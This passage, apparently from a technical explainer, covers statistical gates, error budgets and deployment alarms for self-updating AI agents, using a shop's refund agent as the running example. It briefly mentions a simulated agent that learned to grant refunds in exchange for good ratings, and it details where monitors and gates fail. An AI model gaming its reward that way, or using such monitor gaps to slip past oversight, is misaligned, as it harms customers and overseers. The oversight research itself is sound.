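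Ajarra and Basu (2026) ask for less in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*. They mainly study statistical parity, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. For the shop, this could be the difference in refund rates between two groups of customers. The owner tells the auditor which family of models the update will come from, such as decision trees up to a certain size. The auditor then looks for the prospect class, the members of that family whose parity value is within a tolerance ε of the audited model's. The owner can switch to any of these models without changing the parity value by more than ε, even if many individual decisions change.

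In a weak audit, the auditor has to find one such model. In a strong audit, the auditor has to find them all and include no wrong ones. For a finite family of *N* models and a permitted error probability δ, the number of labelled cases that suffices for a weak audit is of the order of

(18/ε²) × ln(8*N*/δ).

With a tolerance of five percentage points and δ = 5%, an audit needs about 86,000 cases if the owner can choose among 1,000 candidate models, and about 136,000 if there are a million. Halving the tolerance quadruples either figure, so greater precision adds far more cases than a wider choice of models does.

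Most useful families are infinite, so Ajarra and Basu measure their flexibility with a new quantity, the SP dimension. It resembles the VC dimension but ignores differences between models that don't affect how they treat the two groups. For example, straight-line classifiers can accept or reject three suitably placed people in eight ways, but Ajarra and Basu count only five distinct patterns of group treatment. The SP dimension is never larger than the VC dimension.

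A weak audit of a model family is provably possible exactly when the family's SP dimension is finite. The number of cases needed grows at least in proportion to the SP dimension divided by ε². The proposed method's requirement has the same form with an additional logarithmic factor, and it rises if one group is rare. If one group makes up 4% of the sample, the guarantee requires about 6.5 times as many cases as with two equal groups. Families with an infinite VC dimension cannot be audited in either sense, so an auditor can't give the owner advance approval to update to whatever model they like.

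Strong audits of infinite families are harder still. Ajarra and Basu approximate them by sampling a limited number of models from the family and estimating the share in the prospect class. They tested this on criminal-justice records and student grades, with a simple original model and updates to neural networks or random forests. With 1,000 labelled cases, the error in the parity estimate was 2.3 percentage points on the criminal-justice data and 0.8 on the student data. The criminal-justice error would be too large for a shop that allows a difference of only two points between groups.

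These results concern models that make yes-or-no decisions about a fixed population. An owner can name a family of decision trees, but nobody has worked out the SP dimension of a language-model agent that rewrites its own notes, and the agent's customers may change as it does. An auditor of such an agent needs at least to know whether the audited version is still running.

A short behavioural test may not reveal this. Qin and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, models from different companies, 24 multiple-choice questions about permitted behaviour. Both gave the expected answer to every question in all three repetitions, so the test would not have detected a switch from one to the other. A digest of the whole system would detect the switch, but it would also change whenever the agent saved a note. The auditor can use a digest to confirm that the permission boundary is the audited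 one, but for the violation rate, the auditor must require the owner to report later changes to the model, notes and tools.

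## Approving updates one after another

By December, the refund agent relies on 4,000 notes that nobody has tested. The shop can let the agent keep learning and still test it by putting new notes into a candidate version that does not serve customers yet. The candidate replaces the current version only if it passes a test. Every version in service is then frozen, so the shop can test it the same way it tested the October version. But the shop may run such a test every month for years, and each test is another chance for a bad version to pass.

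Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, describe a protocol for systems that improve themselves. The shop could follow it like this:

1. Propose a change. The agent, an engineer or the model's vendor may try it out on development cases as often as they like.
2. Freeze the candidate, including its weights, prompt, notes and tools. Fix the scoring rule and the way of drawing test cases.
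3. Give the test a number and set aside its share of the permitted error before anyone sees a result.
4. Run the candidate on fresh cases, which neither its author nor an earlier test has used.
5. Approve the candidate if the evidence meets the standard. Otherwise keep the old version.
6. Record the result and the error spent, even if the candidate failed or somebody broke off the test.

The numbering must continue after a restart, or the shop could abandon tests that go badly and begin again at number one. The agent must also be unable to change the test cases, the scoring program or the record of how much of the allowed error has been used. The shop tests a month's notes together as one candidate, so it checks them in combination, which it would not do if it approved each note separately.

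### Why a 5% error per test is not enough

Many self-improving agents use a much simpler rule and keep any change that raises the score. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested this rule on small language models that revised their own prompts for school mathematics, with the same 40 problems in every round. When no real improvement was available, the models still adopted 13 to 21 changes per run. Between 72% and 100% of those changes brought no gain on a separate set of 120 problems, and the weakest model lost 4.9 percentage points.

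PACE replaces the rule with an anytime-valid test. It runs both versions on the same problems and ignores those where both succeed or both fail. It starts with an imaginary $1, which grows by half each time only the new version is right and shrinks by half each time only the old one is. PACE adopts the change once the total reaches $20, which takes at least eight wins for the new version. In a second experiment, the proposer could remove one harmful instruction from the prompt. PACE adopted that change and no other in all five runs, while 30% to 42% of the changes adopted under the simple rule brought no gain.

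A candidate that is no better than the current version has at most a 5% chance of passing this test. But suppose the shop receives twenty unacceptable proposals in a row, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing. The chance that it approves at least one is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

After 100 such proposals, it is above 99%. Real proposals include good ones, so these figures apply to a bad run, but the shop can't rule out a bad run in advance.

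ZayxShawn states that the guarantee covers each decision, not the whole run, and argues that a correction across rounds is unnecessary. One such correction was so cautious that it sometimes missed the real improvement. The argument is fair for a prompt that somebody can restore the next morning, but weaker for the shop, which may not recognise a wrongful refund for 60 days.

### Bio-creep

An agent can also get worse even when every test gives the right answer. Approval rules often allow a new version to be slightly worse than the old one, because a small loss may be worth a gain elsewhere. Drug regulators do the same in noninferiority trials. If they compare each new drug only with the last approved one, small losses can add up over many approvals, a problem statisticians call bio-creep.

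Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied this problem for programs that detect disease. They judged updates by sensitivity, the share of sick patients the program detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update was acceptable if it was at most 5 percentage points worse on either measure and better on at least one.

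In one simulation, each proposal is 2.5 points worse than its predecessor on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures alternate. Each proposal is acceptable because a 2.5-point loss is within the 5-point margin. If every proposal were approved, both measures would be down 1.25 points after two updates and 10 points after 16, which is twice the margin, even though no test had made a mistake. In the actual simulation, the tests had limited data and approved only some of the proposals, but both measures still fell by about 7 points over 200 rounds.

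Feng and colleagues compared six approval policies. In a second simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the final specificity, and sensitivity was nearly the same.

| Policy | Steadily worsening proposals | Proposals that rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.7% | 69.7% |
| Approve everything | Ends at guessing | 71.2% |
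| Compare with the last approved version | 71.9% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| Compare with all approved versions and limit the number of bad approvals | 78.1% | 79.9% |
| Compare with all approved versions and limit the ratio of bad approvals to proven improvements | 78.2% | 79.9% |

Comparing each update with the first version keeps the system from sliding below its starting point, but it can still lose later gains. In the second simulation, this policy approved about 42 updates, both good and bad. Comparing each update with every approved version protects both the starting level and the later gains.

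The last two policies also limit errors across tests. The stricter one keeps the expected number of bad approvals at or below 0.2 within a moving window of 15 rounds. Once a test drops out of the window, later tests can use its share of the permitted error, so the limit does not cover the lifetime of the product. Over 200 rounds, it would permit about 2.5 bad approvals on average. Feng and colleagues chose a window because a lifetime limit would leave later tests with almost no permitted error, so good updates would rarely pass.

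Both policies slow down real progress. When every proposal improved on the current version by 4 points, specificity averaged 75.3% over the run under the stricter policy, 77.0% when proposals were compared with the last approved version, and 79.0% when everything was approved.

Error control failed in the last simulation, where conditions changed during the run. The proposed updates were worse than the current version on average but better at certain times, as might happen with a seasonal disease. The stricter policy approved some of them at those times, and specificity ended at 63%, compared with 77% for a program that was never updated. No error budget would prevent this, because the tests correctly measured an improvement that was temporary.

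### Which earlier version to compare with

Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, study the same drift in language-model agents whose tasks fall into categories. A rule might approve any change that raises the average score and costs no category more than a tolerance η. If it compares each candidate only with the current version, a category can lose η at every update, up to most of its range. If it compares with the first version, no category ever falls further below its starting level than

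η + 2ε,

where ε is the largest error in any estimated score. The estimate for the first version may be too high by ε and the estimate for the new one too low, or the reverse, which accounts for the 2. The number of updates does not appear in the formula, because the comparison point never moves. To protect later gains as well, the rule can compare each category with the best level it has reached.

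In one experiment, a language model edited its own prompt for a set of reasoning tasks. When approval depended only on the average score, some category fell well below its starting level during 13 of 30 runs. The loss never showed in the final prompt, so testing only that prompt would have missed it, but users of earlier versions would have encountered it. With either fixed comparison, no category fell that far in any of the 30 runs.

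The error term makes the method hard to use for rare harms. By the paper's formula, comparing two versions on five kinds of case with an error of at most 5 percentage points takes about 1,200 cases of each kind, at 95% confidence for one decision. Reducing the error to half a point takes about 120,000 of each. An error of 5 points is small enough to detect that the agent has become much worse at gift orders, but far too large to check a 0.5% limit.

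### One error budget for all updates

To account for repeated tests, the shop can set an error budget, a total probability of wrong approvals that it divides among all the tests it will ever run. Wu and colleagues use one in the Statistical Gödel Machine, first published in 2025. It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The Statistical Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a statistical test.

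If the total budget is δ, the *k*-th test may use an error of

α_*k* = δ/[*k*(*k* + 1)].

Each share equals δ/*k* − δ/(*k* + 1), so the middle terms cancel when the shares are added. The first *K* tests together use δ − δ/(*K* + 1), which is always below δ. The shop therefore doesn't need to know how many updates there will be. With a budget of 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. In a betting test, the wealth must reach 1/α_*k*, which is $40 in the first test and $2,200 in the tenth.

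The theorem is that the probability of *ever* approving a candidate that is no better than the version it replaces is at most δ. The proof has two steps. First, such a candidate passes test *k* with probability at most α_*k*, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Second, the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the probability of any bad approval is at most α_1 + α_2 + …, which is at most δ.

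The tests do not have to be independent. The tenth candidate can build on everything learned from the first nine tests, as long as the tenth test is valid given that history. Using fresh cases makes the test valid if they come from the distribution the shop cares about.

Wu and colleagues tested the gate on a program that computes integrals and can change how finely it divides the interval. It had only seven settings, and the researchers knew the exact success rate of each, so they could recognise every bad adoption. They simulated 2,000 sequences of 40 proposals.

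| Rule | Sequences with a bad adoption | Final success rate | Paired evaluations per sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt after a quick screening on eight cases | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screen, then test at the 5% level each time | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screen, then test within the shared budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |

The budget prevented all observed bad adoptions but took about 8.9 times as much computation as screening alone. Simple tests at the 5% level did just as well with slightly less computation. When the integrals had to be more accurate, screening alone also led to no bad adoptions, and the gate roughly tripled the computation for no benefit.

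The two tests did differ on artificial updates. Under the shared budget, 0.15% to 0.20% of sequences contained a bad adoption, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% under separate 5% tests. Nearly all of the extra bad adoptions were changes with no effect, and only a handful did harm.

However, later tests under the budget reject more useful updates. For example, a candidate that wins 55% of its comparisons with the current version and loses 45% has an average gain of 0.10. With at most 512 comparisons, it passes a test at the 5% level 28.7% of the time, but it passes the tenth test under the budget only 4.6% of the time. A better test would help only partly, since even with the best possible one, the pass rate would drop from 73.3% to 14.6%. In the artificial sequences where no update gained more than 0.10, an average of 0.32 useful updates per sequence passed under the budget, compared with 1.30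 under separate tests.

The shop can respond by using more cases in later tests. If it caps the number of cases per test instead, approvals may eventually stop. For one class of such schemes, Wu and colleagues prove that the expected number of approvals is finite even if testing continues forever.

The gate has also run on a real learning system, an image classifier, but only for two decisions. The first candidate was right where the old version was wrong on 3,941 of 25,000 test draws, and the reverse was true on 954, so the gate adopted it. The second candidate had scored 0.43 points higher on the development images, but in the test it won 401 comparisons and lost 405, so the gate kept the old version.

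### An average gain can hide a rare harm

All of these gates compare average scores, so even a gate that works as intended can approve a version that handles more cases well but breaks the shop's limit on wrongful refunds. Wu and colleagues note that their theorem does not bound catastrophic losses.

The shop should therefore test the limit itself, with the error budget applied to the claim "at most 0.5% of cases include a wrongful refund". The test from October still works, but the 5% in its formula becomes α_*k*. If the test allows no violations, it needs these numbers of cases:

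| Test number | Permitted error | Clean cases needed | Chance that a version with a true rate of 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 736 | 48% |
| 2 | 0.83% | 956 | 38% |
| 10 | 0.045% | 1,536 | 22% |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 2,438 | 9% |

The probability that the shop ever approves a version above the limit is then at most 5%, as long as the cases remain representative. Bio-creep can't raise the rate above 0.5% through correct approvals, because the limit is fixed. The rate can still rise gradually from 0.1% towards 0.5%, so the shop may also want to compare each version with earlier ones.

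The number of cases grows slowly as the permitted error shrinks, because it depends on the logarithm of that error. Good versions become less likely to pass, as the last column shows, so the shop would do better with larger tests that allow a few violations. Even without larger tests, the first ten tests need about 12,500 fresh cases, or roughly 1,040 hours of review at five minutes per case. That much review is practical for monthly updates, but not for testing every note.

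### Using the same test cases again

The shop can save cases by reusing a test set, if it keeps the results secret. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) presents a method in which the proposer learns only whether the candidate passed. The tenth candidate can then depend on the test cases only through nine earlier yes-or-no answers. If the shop replaces the test set after the third approval, at most two of those nine answers can be yes, which leaves

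1 + 9 + 36 = 46

possible histories. Each leads to one candidate that the proposer could in principle have written down before the first test. The shop doesn't know which history will occur, so it divides the tenth test's permitted error among all 46.

With no violations allowed, about 2,300 cases are then enough for all ten tests, instead of 12,500. Hamm and Zhang prove a similar result. The saving depends on strict secrecy, because an engineer who learns which complaint the agent got wrong and fixes that fault has used information outside the 46 histories. The harness must also delete any notes the agent writes during the test. A good version is less likely to get through 2,300 cases without a violation than a smaller set.

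### Gates for self-evolving agents

Two works from 2026 extend these ideas to agents that rewrite their own harness. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) addresses the problem that an update can change the cases an agent later receives. Its gate computes a lower limit on the gain, using an error budget like the one above, then subtracts a penalty that grows with how much the update shifts the agent's results. If the remainder is too low, the agent keeps its old harness.

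The size of the penalty depends on how strongly the agent's behaviour changes its surroundings. Sengupta sets the strength of this effect by hand because no known method can estimate it during operation with a guarantee on the estimate. Each statistical part of the gate has a published proof, but it is still a conjecture that the error limit holds when the agent writes its own proposals and changes its own data.

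The experiments give little evidence about the gate. The gate accepted no changes in its own test on 52 programming tasks. The agent solved 36 tasks in that run, while an agent with the same configuration solved 29 in the control run. This seven-task difference between identical configurations shows that a rule of adopting whichever version scores higher could have accepted an update that did nothing. Sengupta switched the gate off in the complete system because one round of gating took about 90 minutes, while all the other parts together took about 7.

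Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, observe that agents usually propose changes in response to failures. A repair may help with the failed tasks but damage others. Their rule therefore measures the gain on tasks that failed and the average change, in either direction, on tasks that worked. It approves an update only if the gain outweighs the largest loss consistent with that average change, after allowing for sampling error. If the error probabilities of all steps add up to at most 5%, then with 95% probability the total improvement is at least the sum of the gains guaranteed at each step.

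The rule limits how well the agent can perform. Suppose it allows an average change of 2 points on tasks that worked. The whole change might be a loss, so the rule requires a gain of about 2 points from the tasks that failed. Once the agent succeeds on more than about 98% of tasks, too few failures remain to supply that gain, and the rule can approve no more updates. An agent judged by wrongful refunds alone would stop improving there, well short of 99.5%. A second rule measures each candidate's actual losses and can approve updates past that point, but Cai and colleagues prove that the number of evaluations must then grow, in the worst case, at least in inverse proportion to the remaining failure rate.

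In an experiment with data-science problems, an agent proposed 288 changes to its harness. The rule approved two, although repeated evaluation afterwards suggested that between 26% and 39% of the changes met the target, depending on how the agent generated them. One rejected change had an estimated gain of 14.6 points from failed tasks, but with only 48 validation tasks, the lower limit on that gain was 3.8 points, below the 5 that the rule required. Later runs confirmed that the change was an improvement.

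Their guarantees also concern averages. If customers change their behaviour in response to an update, the shop needs a bound on that effect before it deploys the update. The theory does not provide this bound or ensure that the agent will keep finding improvements.

An operator who finds these gates too strict can control the share of approved updates that are bad, instead of the chance of approving any bad update. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, limit the expected share of approved updates that cause an unacceptable loss. A test that follows nine approvals can allow ten times as much error as a first test while using the same amount of the error budget, because a bad update would be one of ten approvals instead of the only one. Across three benchmarks and two models, updates that made the agent worse were 45.59% of approvals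 under the "keep it if the score rose" rule and 2.78% under their method. The proof assumes that the operator has chosen a large enough correction for reusing test cases.

Allowing 5% of approved updates to be bad suits changes that are easy to reverse, such as changes to the tone of the agent's replies. For the refund limit, that share could mean five bad versions among 100 approvals, and a single one might pay out thousands of dollars before the reviews come in.

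### Changes that regulators approve in advance

Regulators of learning systems have to decide whether every update needs a new review. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally approved medical software only in locked form. In 2019 it proposed that manufacturers describe in advance the changes they intend to make and a procedure for checking them. The proposal did not specify what this procedure should look like, and Feng and colleagues designed their policies to provide one.

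The idea is now part of US law. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in force since December 2022, lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. In final guidance from December 2024, the FDA recommends three parts for AI-enabled devices:

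- A description of the planned modifications, which should be few and specific enough to test.
- A modification protocol, which covers the data, the retraining, the performance tests with their acceptance criteria, and the way updates reach users.
- An impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each modification and of all of them together, and compares the modified device with the unmodified one.

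The comparison with the unmodified device guards against bio-creep, and the assessment of combined effects addresses updates that are safe individually but not together. However, the guidance lets the manufacturer choose the statistical method. Unless an FDA reviewer objects, a plan could allow a 5% chance of error in each test without limiting the total chance of error across the series.

The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure that establishes whether a system meets the Act's requirements. For systems that keep learning after release, changes "shall not constitute a substantial modification" if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires a detailed description of the changes to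 the system and its performance, and of the technical solutions that keep it in compliance.

The two schemes differ in who examines this evidence. The FDA reviews a plan before the device reaches the market. Under the AI Act, providers of most high-risk systems outside regulated products do the assessment themselves and keep the documentation ready for the authorities.

The Act as adopted in 2024 set these rules to apply from 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A provider can find the date that applies to its system in the current consolidated text.

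A yearly retraining on new scans fits either scheme well. An agent that writes its own tools fits neither well, because nobody can describe a tool before the agent has invented it. If the refund agent did need such approval, the shop could declare that only the notes may change, and submit the fixed monitor, the 0.5% limit and the error budget as the means of keeping those changes within bounds.

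## Monitoring the system in use

Even if nobody changes an approved version, it can exceed the 0.5% limit when the mix of cases changes. In the earlier example, gift orders made up 4% of the shop's cases and led to wrongful refunds 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for other orders. If gift orders rise to 20% of cases before Christmas, the overall rate climbs from 0.5% to about 2.1%, even though the agent handles each kind of order exactly as it did in the test.

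Customers' behavior can change too, for example after a forum post explains which story gets a refund. The system can also change, if the vendor replaces the model or an engineer edits the prompt. The shop can detect changes to the system without statistics, by comparing the model, prompt, tools and notes in use with the versions it tested. It can detect changes in the world or in customers' behavior only from the data.

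### Inputs, scores and outcomes

Changes in the inputs are the quickest to detect. The shop can count gift orders on the day they arrive, without a reviewer. If their share has changed sharply, cases no longer resemble those from July to September, so a condition of the bound has failed. The shop should then stop quoting the figure. But the change doesn't show that the rate is above 0.5%. If gift orders fell to 1% of cases, for example, the rate would drop to about 0.2%.

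To calculate a new rate from the new mix, the shop has to assume that each kind of order still goes wrong as often as before. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies how far this assumption helps an operator who wants a system to answer at least a given share of new questions, with at most a given share of the answers wrong. Unlabelled new questions are enough to show what share the system would answer, but the error rate has to come from labelled old cases, reweighted to match the new mix. The method certified 583 of 1,024 test settings when it had the exact weights, but only 8 when it had to estimate them. It made no false certifications in either case. On a real shift, from the question set SQuAD to questions about news articles, it certified nothing.

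The agent's risk scores are available just as quickly, and a sudden rise is a good reason to investigate. But scores can stay level while errors increase. Kotte measured the average confidence of five models on two sets of general-knowledge questions. It was about 81% on both, but the models got 44% of one set wrong and 80% of the other. An operator who watched only the average confidence would not have noticed the switch from one set to the other.

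The bound limits wrongful refunds, so only outcomes, as judged by reviewers, provide direct evidence of whether it still holds. The shop can use changes in inputs and scores to decide when to review more cases.

### An alarm for the refund agent

The shop draws closed cases at random, and a reviewer judges each one 60 days after payment, as the bound specifies. The null hypothesis is that each case has at most a 0.5% chance of including a wrongful refund, whatever happened in earlier cases. A running score starts at 1 and changes with each verdict:

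- A wrongful refund multiplies the score by 4.
- A correct case multiplies it by about 0.985.
- The alarm goes off when the score reaches 100.

The two factors compare a rate of 2%, which the shop wants to detect quickly, with the permitted 0.5%. A wrongful refund is 0.02/0.005 = 4 times as likely at the higher rate, and a correct case is 0.98/0.995 ≈ 0.985 times as likely. If the true rate is exactly 0.5%, the expected multiplier is

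0.005 × 4 + 0.995 × (0.98/0.995) = 1.

As with the bets in the test before release, the score then has at most a 1 in 100 chance of reaching 100, however long the alarm runs. The program should use the exact fraction 0.98/0.995, because rounding it up to 0.985 makes the expected multiplier slightly larger than 1, so the 1% limit no longer quite holds.

The test before release checked for evidence that the rate was below 0.5%. This alarm is triggered by evidence that the rate is above 0.5%, so the lack of an alarm doesn't prove that the agent complies.

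Four wrongful refunds in quick succession are enough to set it off, since 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256. In general, the speed depends on how fast the logarithm of the score grows. At a true rate of 2%, the average growth per case is

0.02 × ln 4 + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.995) ≈ 0.0128.

The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.61, which gives an estimate of about 360 labelled cases, on average, before the alarm goes off. The exact average is nearer 400, because the last wrongful refund usually raises the score well past 100. If the shop reviews only one case in twenty, it closes about 7,200 cases for every 360 it labels.

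If the shop closes 200 cases a day and the rate is 2%, it pays four wrongful refunds a day until the alarm goes off.

| Cases reviewed | Cases closed before the alarm | Wrongful refunds meanwhile | Wrongful refunds if each verdict takes 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 360 | 7 | 247 |
| One in twenty | 7,200 | 144 | 384 |

At five minutes per case, reviewing every case takes almost 17 hours a day, and reviewing one in twenty takes 50 minutes. With the 60-day wait, reviewing every case takes twenty times the work but prevents only about a third of the wrongful refunds. The shop would gain more by getting verdicts sooner than by reviewing more cases.

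This alarm is also poor at detecting small increases. If the rate settles at 1%, twice the limit, the score shrinks slightly on average and may never reach 100. An alarm tuned to 1% would multiply its score by 2 for each wrongful refund and by about 0.995 for each correct case, and would need about 2,400 labelled cases to reach 100 at that rate. The shop can run both alarms and act when the average of their scores reaches 100, which keeps the chance of a false alarm at 1%.

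### When a good record delays the alarm

If the first 1,000 reviewed cases include one wrongful refund, the score falls to about 0.000001. If the rate then jumps to 2%, the score has to recover from that low value, which takes about 1,430 labelled cases instead of 360. With one case in twenty reviewed, that means nearly five months and more than 570 wrongful refunds, not counting the wait for verdicts.

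The shop can avoid this by starting an additional score every month. It should keep the older scores running, because ten reviews a day yield only about 300 verdicts a month, often too few for a new score to reach 100 before the next one starts. Each score has a 1% chance of a false alarm, so twelve scores have a combined chance of up to 12%. To keep the total at 1%, the shop can divide it among the scores, as it divides the error budget among updates. With the same formula, the twelfth score would have to reach 15,600, which takes about 750 labelled cases at a rate of 2%. That is slower than a new score that only has to reach 100, but about twice as fast as a score that has already processed 1,000 good cases.

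### Thresholds under changed data

A threshold on the agent's risk score can also go out of date. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, in 16 combinations of model and datasets. Some models moved from finding names in news reports to finding them in social media posts or Wikipedia articles. Others moved from trivia questions to questions that people had typed into Google. The target was for at most 10% of the released outputs to be wrong. The fixed thresholds missed this target in 14 of the 16 combinations and released almost no outputs in the other two.

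An adaptive method, which moved the threshold after each released output, also failed on 14 transfers at all seven step sizes tested. This is weak evidence against adaptive thresholds in general, because the rule, as Kotte writes it, lowers the reliability score required for release after an error, so more outputs get through. In half of the runs, the method withheld at most 10% of outputs although 45% to 75% of the model's answers were wrong. In a milder test that kept the data in their original order, the adaptive method missed the target in 1 of 25 cases, compared with 15 for fixed thresholds.

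Kotte also tested a monitor with full feedback, which learns whether each output was right, including those it withheld. It releases outputs only at thresholds that the evidence so far supports. It certified none of the 16 transfers, so it released nothing and broke no target. That was reasonable, since the models' error rates on the new datasets ranged from 40% to 84%. When Kotte relaxed the target to 40%, the monitor released 56% of one model's outputs on the transfer from news to social media and stayed within the target.

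*Conformal Selective Acting* keeps a separate betting score for each of 15 thresholds. Each score grows with evidence that the error rate at its threshold is *below* the target, and the method releases outputs at the loosest threshold that has passed. The experiments used medical exam questions and school mathematics problems in 16 settings, and ran each setting ten times. Most settings put the questions in a misleading order, such as easy ones before hard ones. The table shows six of the ten methods.

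| Method | Settings where it broke the target | Settings where it released nothing | Runs that broke the target, out of 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal Selective Acting | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Conformal risk control | 4 | 9 | 36 |
| Learn then Test | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Adaptive threshold | 15 | 0 | 135 |
| Fixed threshold | 14 | 0 | 136 |
| Release everything | 16 | 0 | 160 |

Conformal Selective Acting was the only method that never missed the target, but in nine settings it met the target by never acting. Not acting is right when no threshold is safe, though the operator then needs people to do the work.

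Two details limit its use for the refund agent. First, its theorem allows the error rate to exceed the target by an amount that shrinks as the method releases more outputs. In the paper's main experiments, this amount was 1.2 to 3.0 percentage points, which may be tolerable for a 20% target but not for a 0.5% target. Second, the basic version never withdraws a threshold it has certified, so it would keep releasing outputs after the model got worse. Another version restarts at fixed intervals. The paper recommends 1,000 to 2,000 outputs between restarts under moderate change, and 200 to 500 if the model changes quickly. After each restart, the method needs roughly 100 to 400 outputs to certify a threshold again.

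### Late, missing and selective labels

The methods differ in what they have to learn about the agent's actions.

| Method | Feedback it needs during use |
|---|---|
| Threshold set once | None |
| Reweighting for a new mix of inputs | Unlabelled new cases |
| Adaptive threshold | The outcome of each released action |
| Refund alarm | The outcomes of a random sample of cases |
| Conformal Selective Acting | A verdict on every proposal, including withheld ones, or on a random sample of all proposals |
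| Kotte's full-feedback monitor | A verdict on every proposal, including withheld ones |

The experiments with Conformal Selective Acting used an automatic checker that gave immediate verdicts, whereas the shop has a reviewer and a 60-day wait. The method still works with late verdicts if the system queues the pending ones and updates the score only when they arrive.

The refund alarm can use a queue too, but each case should enter the score only when its 60 days are over, even if the shop already knows the refund was wrongful. Some wrongful refunds are discovered within days, while a correct refund counts as correct only after 60. If the shop enters the wrongful ones immediately, the score rises too fast. At the permitted rate of 0.5%, a week of 1,400 cases contains about seven wrongful refunds. If the shop reviews every case and discovers four of the seven that week, before any correct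 case has counted, the score reaches 256 and triggers a false alarm.

A separate alarm can use evidence that arrives sooner, such as a courier's report within a week. It would need its own limit, because courier reports contradict only some of the wrongful refunds. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026), a proposal for estimating risk continually, describes prediction-powered risk monitoring, which combines a small number of true labels with many labels from a model and still limits false alarms. The shop could have a language model judge every case on the same day and use the reviewers' verdicts to correct for the model's mistakes. However, those verdicts would always be at least 60 days old, and a new kind of fraud might mislead the language model as well as the agent.

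Labels missing by chance do little harm, since the score stays where it is and the alarm just takes longer. Gaps caused by the agent's own conduct are more harmful, for example if it stops recording why it paid. The rule that an undecidable refund counts as wrongful covers this case.

Reviewers also shouldn't choose which cases to check, because picking suspicious ones exaggerates the violation rate and picking easy ones understates it. The sparse version of *Conformal Selective Acting* checks outputs at random with known probabilities and weights the results to correct for them, much as a tester does after oversampling hard cases. In a test on mathematics problems with a 40% target, the method certified its first threshold after about 70 outputs when it checked every one, and after about 705 when it checked one in ten. With the sparser checks, 6 in 20 runs broke the target at some point,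 up from 1 in 20, although the average error rate fell. The theorem allows some excess over the target, which may explain the increase, but an operator should not expect sparse checks to work as well as full ones.

A more basic problem is that when the monitor blocks a refund, nobody finds out whether paying it would have done harm. The refund alarm remains valid, because it can skip withheld cases and test the rate among those the agent decides. Kotte proves that this holds even when the system chooses what to release, as long as it makes each choice before the outcome is known. But such an alarm can't show that the monitor is too strict. When Conformal Selective Acting gets verdicts only on released outputs, it can't certify a looser threshold, so it keeps the current one.

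Kotte also proves that, if conditions can change arbitrarily, no method that learns only the outcomes of released actions can guarantee that their error rate never exceeds the target. In the proof, an adversary waits for the first release and makes it wrong, so the error rate starts at 100%. This adversary would also defeat a method with full feedback, because such a method also learns the outcome only after deciding to release. In practice, full feedback still helps because the operator can find out how risky a kind of action is without releasing any.

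The shop can recover some of this information. When the monitor refers a proposed refund to a person, a reviewer can later judge whether the agent's proposal was justified, since the customer's entitlement to the refund doesn't depend on who paid it. The shop could also release a small random share of the refunds it would normally withhold, perhaps only those under $20. It shouldn't do this with blocked emails, because it can't take back customer data once someone outside has it.

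### What to do when the alarm goes off

The alarm is strong evidence that the rate has been above 0.5%, so the shop should stop quoting the bound immediately. The alarm doesn't show how far the rate is above the limit, or why. Banerjee and Raju propose a model that assigns risk to a system's data, hardware and algorithms, but they acknowledge that behaviour alone may not identify the source. Running the October version and the current one on the same recent cases can help the shop find the cause. If only the current version does badly, an update probably caused the problem. If both do badly, the cases have probably changed.

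That comparison takes time, and about four more wrongful refunds go out with each day of delay, so the first response should work whatever the cause. The monitor can automatically lower the limit for unattended refunds, as in the Christmas example, or send all gift orders to a person. The shop might do this when the score reaches 20, which takes about 230 labelled cases at a rate of 2%. Under the null hypothesis, the chance of reaching that score is at most 5%. A false alarm at this threshold takes some staff time and annoys some customers, so the shop can tolerate more of them than it could if every alarm closed the service.

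Returning to an earlier version helps if an update caused the problem. The shop has to restore the model, prompt, notes and tools together, because nobody has tested the old prompt with the new notes. The vendor may also have withdrawn the old model. If the cause is a rush of gift orders, the October version will do no better, since its 0.5% limit applied to a mix of orders with few gifts.

Freezing an agent so that it stops learning is easy and prevents it from picking up new bad behavior, but it doesn't remove the bad behavior the agent has already learned. The simulated service agent that learned to grant refunds for good ratings would have kept granting them if someone had frozen it after its collapse. A frozen agent also can't adapt when customers change, and a fraudster who finds a story that works can use it every day. Freezing is still a useful first step, because the shop can then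 investigate a system that isn't changing.

If narrower permissions don't bring the rate down, or if the alarm concerns something worse than losing money, the shop should stop the service and have people handle the cases. It should rehearse this beforehand, because staff will need to know which payments are still waiting for confirmation and will have to answer 200 customers a day.

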